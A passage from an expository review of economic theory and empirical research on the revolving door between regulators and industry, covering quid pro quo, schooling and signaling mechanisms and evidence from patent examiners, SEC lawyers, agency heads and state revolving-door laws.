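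People who deal with each other repeatedly can often solve this problem, since each can punish the other for a broken promise. But managers and regulators hold their posts for limited terms. If both leave at the same time, neither can punish the other for a promise broken at the end. The regulator has no reason to keep prices up in her last year, so the manager has no reason to invest in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Salant found that incentives to invest are minimal when terms run concurrently.

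He showed that staggered terms combined with a revolving door can produce better results if each side bases its actions on what happened before. A regulator near the end of her term then still has something to lose, because the company can refuse her a job if she breaks her promise on prices. If she keeps it, the manager who stays on has a reason to hire her, since he will soon need her successor to trust him.

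As in the quid pro quo mechanism, the regulator allows prices above the lowest that the company would accept, and the company later gives him a job. An outsider who saw only the prices and the job could not distinguish Salant's regulator from a captured one. But in Salant's model, the company's customers get a plant they would otherwise have lacked, and pay less for it than it is worth to them. So the argument applies only to industries with large, irreversible investments, and only as long as the government has no better way to make its promises credible. If a court would enforce a fair return on the plant, the company would not need the regulator's goodwill. The argument also does not help to justify leniency on safety or pollution, where leniency encourages the company to spend less.

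### Rules that make their authors valuable

The schooling mechanism also has a drawback. A regulator who expects to sell her knowledge of the rules gains if they are hard to understand, so regulators who also write the rules have a reason to make them complicated.

Brezis (2017), in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, calls what such a regulator accumulates "bureaucratic capital". It consists of unnecessary rules, whose loopholes she knows because she designed them, and of good relationships with lower-level officials who will still be at the agency when she has left. Brezis treats it as a product with a market, in which regulators are the sellers and firms the buyers. The head of an agency gets

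V = w + qH − E

where w is her lifetime salary, H is the amount of bureaucratic capital she creates, q is what firms pay for each unit and E is the effort it costs her.

In Brezis's model, this capital is wasteful because a firm benefits from hiring a former regulator only if that person knows more than the former regulators its competitors have hired. If every firm hires someone equally knowledgeable, they all pay for the knowledge but none produces more than it would have without it, and the rules that made the knowledge valuable remain in force.

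Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, discuss a similar idea called "regulatory schooling", which they credit to their editor. On this view, the revolving door does harm by making regulation too complex, even if no one is lenient. Lucca and his coauthors write that their data on bank regulators' careers cannot settle whether this happens in practice, but Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, found more complex rules under agency heads who had moved between government and business.

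The danger is greatest when the officials who leave are the ones who write the rules. Brezis's model covers only the heads of agencies, who have that power. A junior examiner cannot change the rules and can raise her market value only by learning them well, which is the favorable kind of schooling. This suggests that a government worried about complexity should look first at its senior officials.

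Brezis also prefers this account to the theory of capture because she regards capture as unlawful in most Western countries and finds it hard to believe that fraud explains such a common practice. But a job can reward leniency without any explicit bargain, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, so the frequency of the revolving door is weak evidence against the quid pro quo mechanism. Knowledge of needless rules and a reputation for leniency could both help the same official find a job.

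### Able people on modest salaries

Brezis argues that even if bureaucratic capital is a waste, governments have a reason to let officials profit from it, because the prospect of an industry job attracts able people to public posts that pay less than they could earn elsewhere.

Suppose, in her equation for V, that the salary is 100, that firms pay 4 per unit of bureaucratic capital and that creating H units costs H²/2 in effort. The regulator creates 4 units, for which firms later pay her 16, and her effort costs 8. The post is then worth 108 to her, so the government can recruit someone who would earn up to 108 in private practice. If it banned industry jobs and kept the salary at 100, it would have to hire someone less able.

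Brezis concludes that a government that wants economic growth should allow some bureaucratic capital, but that the market produces too much of it. In the example, the post would still be worth 107.5 to the regulator if she created 3 units instead of 4, so the fourth unit barely helps recruitment but burdens the public with another unnecessary rule. It would be better to discourage such rules than to ban regulators from taking industry jobs. For instance, people with no plans to join the industry could review the agency's drafts.

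In a later paper, *Regulating the revolving door of regulators*, Brezis (2023) describes the choice as one between incompetence and greed. Low salaries fill agencies with people who make honest mistakes, and the revolving door replaces some of them with more capable people who look after their own interests. Brezis would accept some greed as long as it stays within the law.

The recruitment argument doesn't depend on needless rules. De Chiara and Schwarz note that officials may accept a lower salary because regulatory experience will help them get a well-paid job later. Firms then pay part of the cost of a good civil service and get useful skills in return. But if firms are paying for help with rules that should not exist, the public bears the cost of those rules, which offsets part of the saving on public salaries.

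Able people who join a regulator for the sake of a later job also tend to leave. Lucca and his coauthors used online résumés to trace the careers of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. Those with more education stayed less time, because more of them left for the private sector. About 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, the three economists caution that restricting such moves may make it even harder for agencies to attract and keep talented people.

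This is a reasonable concern, but figures on who leaves cannot show how many of the well-educated recruits would have turned down the post if it had not led to other jobs. One would need that number to know how much harm a ban would do. A ban might also keep some of those who joined anyway at the agency for longer.

De Chiara and Schwarz find that a government may prefer officials who are less skilled at detecting unsafe products. An expert who often finds proof that a product is unsafe can do the firm more harm, so the firm has more reason to capture her, and the government may have to spend more to keep her honest. An agency that uses the prospect of industry jobs to attract better experts may therefore need stronger protection against capture.

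## Tests that tell the mechanisms apart

The regulator ends up in an industry job under all three mechanisms, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. A regulator who trades leniency for a job should favor the firm that later hires her, but one who hopes to sell her knowledge or show her ability has no reason to. The mechanisms also differ in when firms should hire and in what should happen to the rules.

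| | Quid pro quo | Schooling | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the future employer | More lenient than toward other firms | No special favors | No special favors, and tough in general |
| When firms hire | After they have received favors | When rules or enforcement become more demanding | After the regulator has done difficult work well |
| Complexity of rules | No clear prediction | Higher, if the regulator writes them | No clear prediction |

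Hiring for access to old colleagues is hard to distinguish from schooling, because in both cases the firm benefits after the hire.

A career move alone does not show which mechanism is at work, because such moves would occur under any of them. They are also common. Duchin and Wang found that 64 percent of the people who headed federal agencies between 2000 and 2022 went to the private sector after stepping down. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found former agency officials in top positions at more than half of 12,869 companies. They also describe a case of improper exchange. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, received a nine-month jail sentence for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion aircraft lease from Boeing, her future employer. The evidence in that case was her guilty plea, which few other cases have.

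If officials who left for industry were more lenient than those who stayed, that doesn't show they were lenient in order to get jobs, because lenient officials may simply be more likely to leave. Suppose an agency has 100 officials. Half believe in light regulation and approve 70 percent of applications, while the other half are cautious and approve 50 percent. Industry jobs appeal more to the first group, so 30 of them leave, compared with 10 of the cautious ones. The officials who left had approved 65 percent of applications and those who stayed approve 57 percent, even though nobody changed a decision in the hope of a job. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, raise this objection to much of the earlier research. A better test is to compare how the same official treats different firms, or to examine how officials respond when a new law makes an industry job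 less valuable.

### Dal Bó and the early studies

Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed the field before most of the better tests existed. He began with Stigler and Peltzman, then used Laffont and Tirole's model to explain how influence works inside an agency. He treated the revolving door as one of several channels of influence, alongside lobbying with information, threats against officials and pressure on committees. He then reviewed the evidence, including evidence on whether it matters how a state selects its regulators.

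The early evidence on careers came largely from the Federal Communications Commission. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) reports that studies by Gormley in 1979 and Cohen in 1986 found that commissioners who had worked in the industry supported it more. Dal Bó objected that neither study could easily separate the effect of a commissioner's career from his party's. A president who wants light regulation may appoint people from his own party who happen to have worked in industry, and they might have voted the same way without that background.

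Emery and Faccio report that Cohen, unlike Gormley, found industry background unimportant in explaining regulators' votes. A 1990 study by Spiller found that regulators who had presided over lenient periods were more likely to get industry jobs after leaving office. That fits the quid pro quo mechanism, but it would also happen if regulators who favor light regulation are more willing to work in industry.

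Dal Bó had concluded that evidence on capture was scarce. Some years later, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter wrote that this was still broadly true, though becoming less so. They warned that simple correlations between special interests and regulatory outcomes were no longer good enough.

### Patent examiners and the firms that hire them

The best evidence on how officials treat a future employer comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied 1,023,669 patent applications from late 2001 to 2015 (figures from the 2024 revision). Inventors usually apply through law firms, which also hire examiners and pay them more than the government does. Within each narrow technical unit, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so an examiner cannot choose easy applications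 from a firm she likes. Supervisors rarely review her decisions closely.

Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6 to 17.6 percent) higher for firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate controls for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success, so it reflects an examiner's special treatment of a particular firm. The difference between lenient and cautious officials in the earlier example cannot explain it.

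The examiners also favored firms that did not hire them. With the same controls, the grant rate was 5 percentage points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. An explicit bargain with one firm can't explain this. But an examiner who wants to live in Chicago doesn't know which firm there will have a vacancy, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with several.

An examiner might also approve more of a firm's applications, and later apply for a job there, because she thinks highly of the firm. Three findings make this less likely. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that they were weaker than usual. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, whereas a sincere good opinion of a firm should not depend on hiring. And examiners who later left for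 law firms were more generous to firms near their old college, which they had chosen before joining the patent office, while examiners who stayed were not.

This is strong evidence for an unspoken quid pro quo. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding, or even a social norm, would produce the same pattern as an explicit agreement. They also caution that the prospect of a job may make examiners work harder, which their comparison would miss because extra care over every application would not show up as a difference between firms. So an examiner could be learning skills that benefit the public while also favoring a future employer.

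### Lawyers who leave the SEC

Lawyers who leave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for private practice appear to have been tougher than their colleagues while at the agency. DeHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31 percent of the lawyers had left for private law firms. Because 93 percent of the cases settled, winning was a poor measure of effort, so the researchers measured the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution and whether it charged the company's chief executive.

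In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms obtained larger sums than other lawyers. There was no difference in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. The pattern became clearer when deHaan and his coauthors counted how often each lawyer's new firm had defended clients against the SEC. One more such case was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. These results fit both the schooling and signaling explanations, because specialized firms have the most use for a lawyer's knowledge of the SEC and are best able to judge her work. The researchers could not separate the two explanations and grouped them as the "human capital" hypothesis.

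Able lawyers may get better results and also leave more often, even if they aren't trying to impress future employers. The researchers controlled for Ivy League law degrees and SEC experience, but these are rough measures of ability. They argue that if ability explained everything, lawyers who joined other firms should have been tougher too, and they were not. But specialized firms may be better at picking the most able lawyers, in which case the prospect of the job would not have changed anyone's behavior.

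Lawyers could also have shown leniency earlier, by dropping an investigation before any charges were filed. The SEC does not disclose which investigations it drops, so the data would not include these cases. DeHaan and his coauthors tried to get around this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which are hard to drop, so any leniency would have to appear in the charges. They found no sign of it. They did find weaker enforcement on some measures in two groups with more scope for trading on contacts: lawyers based in Washington who joined specialized firms, and lawyers whose new firms employed many SEC alumni.

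The study found no systematic difference in toughness for people who move the other way, from private law firms to the SEC, though this finding rests on only 195 observations. More recent research on the SEC staff who review company filings is less reassuring. In Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, Kubic, Silva and Toynbee write that old professional identities take several years to weaken, and that cooling-off periods of one or two years may be too short for such loyalties to fade.

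The patent and SEC results are compatible because the first mostly concerns favoritism toward a particular firm and the second how tough departing officials are in general. An official can be tough on most firms and still favor one. Elisabeth Kempf's 2020 study of 245 credit analysts at Moody's, as Emery and Faccio summarize it, found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but that an analyst who was lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. These analysts rated securities for a private company, so the result may not carry over to government. But it fits the argument in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) that the revolving door is not a single practice.

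### Agency heads and complicated rules

Duchin and Wang studied the heads of 50 federal agencies, who have far more power over the rules than a trial lawyer does. Under heads who had moved between government and business, agencies brought 53 percent more enforcement actions a year and imposed penalties almost six times as large. Their rules were 45 to 60 percent more likely to be more complex than average. Duchin and Wang measured complexity by counting words, terms of obligation such as "shall" and "must", and logical connectors such as "if" and "or".

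The enforcement figures count against a simple version of capture. The complexity figures match what the schooling hypothesis predicts when regulators can write the rules that make their knowledge valuable. But a rule may be long and full of conditions because its subject is difficult, or because an expert wanted to deal with exceptions properly. Presidents might also pick agency heads with business experience when they expect a lot of difficult rule-making. The study compares heads of the same agency, which removes lasting differences between agencies but not this selection effect. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), the newer version of the study, again reports more regulation, stricter enforcement and more complex rules.

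### When firms hire

If firms hire regulators for their knowledge, they should hire most when regulation is hardest to deal with. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for the private sector during periods of intense enforcement. Duchin and Wang cite similar findings that more bank regulators left in states where regulators were tougher, and that audit firms hired former staff of their regulator after it had criticized the firms in inspection reports.

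This is some evidence against the quid pro quo mechanism, which predicts that leniency leads to jobs. But it doesn't show that individual regulators became tougher in order to be hired. A bank in trouble with its regulator might want someone who understands the rules, has proven ability or can call an old colleague. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Duchin and Wang cite a 2024 study by Katic and Kim, who found that companies received faster approvals from the Department of Agriculture before they appointed its former officials, as payment for leniency would predict.

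To compare what companies receive before and after a hire, Emery and Faccio traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions between 2000 and 2018 and matched them with government contracts. After a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its probability of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74 to 87 percent higher than it had been three or more years before the appointment. Recent experience evidently mattered, because there was no increase after companies appointed people who had left government longer ago, half of whom had been out for at least 14 years.

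There was also an increase, of 75 percent, in the year before the appointment. The job could have been a reward for that increase. But the increase was no larger for officials in the most powerful posts, who could do the biggest favors, and a company that has just won a contract may want help in carrying it out. Emery and Faccio therefore favor the knowledge explanation, though they count personal connections as a form of knowledge. Their data would not distinguish an official who knows how to write a good bid from one who knows whom to call.

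Later changes to the contracts suggest that the government did not share in the benefit. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate a contract after appointing a former official, and the resulting price increases were 24 percent larger. This happened mainly with simpler contracts, which should need fewer changes, so the officials were probably not just helping with unusually difficult work.

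The contracts that follow a hire don't rule out the quid pro quo mechanism either. If a hire encourages officials still at the agency to be lenient, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, their favors come after the hire.

### What investors make of a hire

Investors seem to value former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, examined financial firms that hired people from the Federal Reserve, the SEC and other American financial regulators between 2001 and 2015. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its shares rose an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. The average rise was 0.8 percent when the hire was one of the top three executives or a board member.

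For a bank worth $10 billion, a 0.6 percent increase is $60 million. Investors would pay that much more for the bank whether they expected the new executive to prevent $60 million in bad loans or to talk her old agency out of $60 million in fines, so the price shows only that they expect a gain. A job that merely repaid past leniency should not raise the price, because the bank would already have had the benefit and would now be paying for it. A job that encouraged serving officials to be lenient could raise it.

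How firms behave after hiring a former regulator is more informative. Emery and Faccio report that Shive and Forster found that firms became less risky afterward, in part because they did more to manage their risks. This favors the expertise explanation, unless the firms had already decided to become more cautious and made the hire as part of that plan.

### What officials do to keep their options open

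All these studies observe officials' careers only after they leave office. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a way to detect interest in industry jobs while officials are still in office. For a year after senior officials leave, federal law bars them from contacting their old agency and from representing or advising foreign entities. The law defines seniority by basic pay, with a threshold of $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to stay valuable to future employers therefore has a reason to earn slightly less than that.

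In federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, Kalmenovitz and his coauthors found unusually many officials just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the SEC. They estimate that 49 percent of regulators at these agencies responded to the rule, giving up an average of 7.4 percent of their potential pay, or about $6,400 a year. The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence, because the estimates changed greatly between drafts. The figures above are from October 2023. A draft from that July has 31 percent of regulators and 15 percent of pay, and Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarizes a still earlier draft, has 32 percent and 5 percent.

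The SEC provides a good check because its staff were exempt from the rule until 2013. Officials there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended, which is hard to explain except by a wish to avoid the restriction.

By the test that De Chiara and Schwarz proposed, the clustering also suggests that officials expect employers to value access. These officials give up pay to avoid a ban on contact, but the ban should not matter much to firms that want knowledge or ability, since a former official may still give advice behind the scenes. Officials just below the threshold were also more likely to leave the government, and those who left were more likely to go into lobbying.

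This interest does not by itself show that they are lenient. Agencies with clustering imposed fewer rules and less paperwork than other agencies, but they also had more independence and regulated better-paying industries, so the comparison is weak. The change at the SEC allows a better one. After the restriction took effect, attorneys above the threshold had worse job prospects in industry, and they increased their enforcement activity relative to those below it. Apparently, the prospect of a good job had made them enforce less.

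This is the most direct evidence that the revolving door softened enforcement at the SEC, and it is hard to reconcile with a general claim that career prospects made its lawyers tougher. One weakness is that attorneys who cared most about industry jobs had a reason to stay below the threshold, so those above it may increasingly have been attorneys who cared less about those jobs. Another is that an attorney who wants to impress law firms might bring a few difficult cases instead of many easy ones, which would make her look lenient in a count of enforcement actions.

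State laws have produced mixed results. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that had restricted the jobs public employees could take after leaving government with prices in states that had not yet done so. These laws covered much of the public sector and almost never mentioned utility commissioners, so the states probably didn't adopt them because of electricity prices. After a state passed such a law, the growth of industrial electricity prices slowed for about three years and then returned to its earlier path. Household and commercial prices did not respond.

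If utilities had been offering commissioners jobs in exchange for higher prices, one would expect revolving-door laws to benefit households too. Law and Long suggest that the laws may instead have given more influence to another organized group, large industrial customers, and that regulators eventually had to let prices rise to match costs. The laws did affect careers, as commissioners in states that had them were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterward. These commissioners also served shorter terms, which may have left the commissions less experienced.

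Insurance regulation gives a clearer result. In a 2020 study that Emery and Faccio describe, Tenekedjieva found that 38 percent of state insurance commissioners whose terms ended between 2000 and 2018 then took jobs in the industry. Commissioners supervised insurers' finances more leniently before such moves, and supervision was stricter where state law restricted them.
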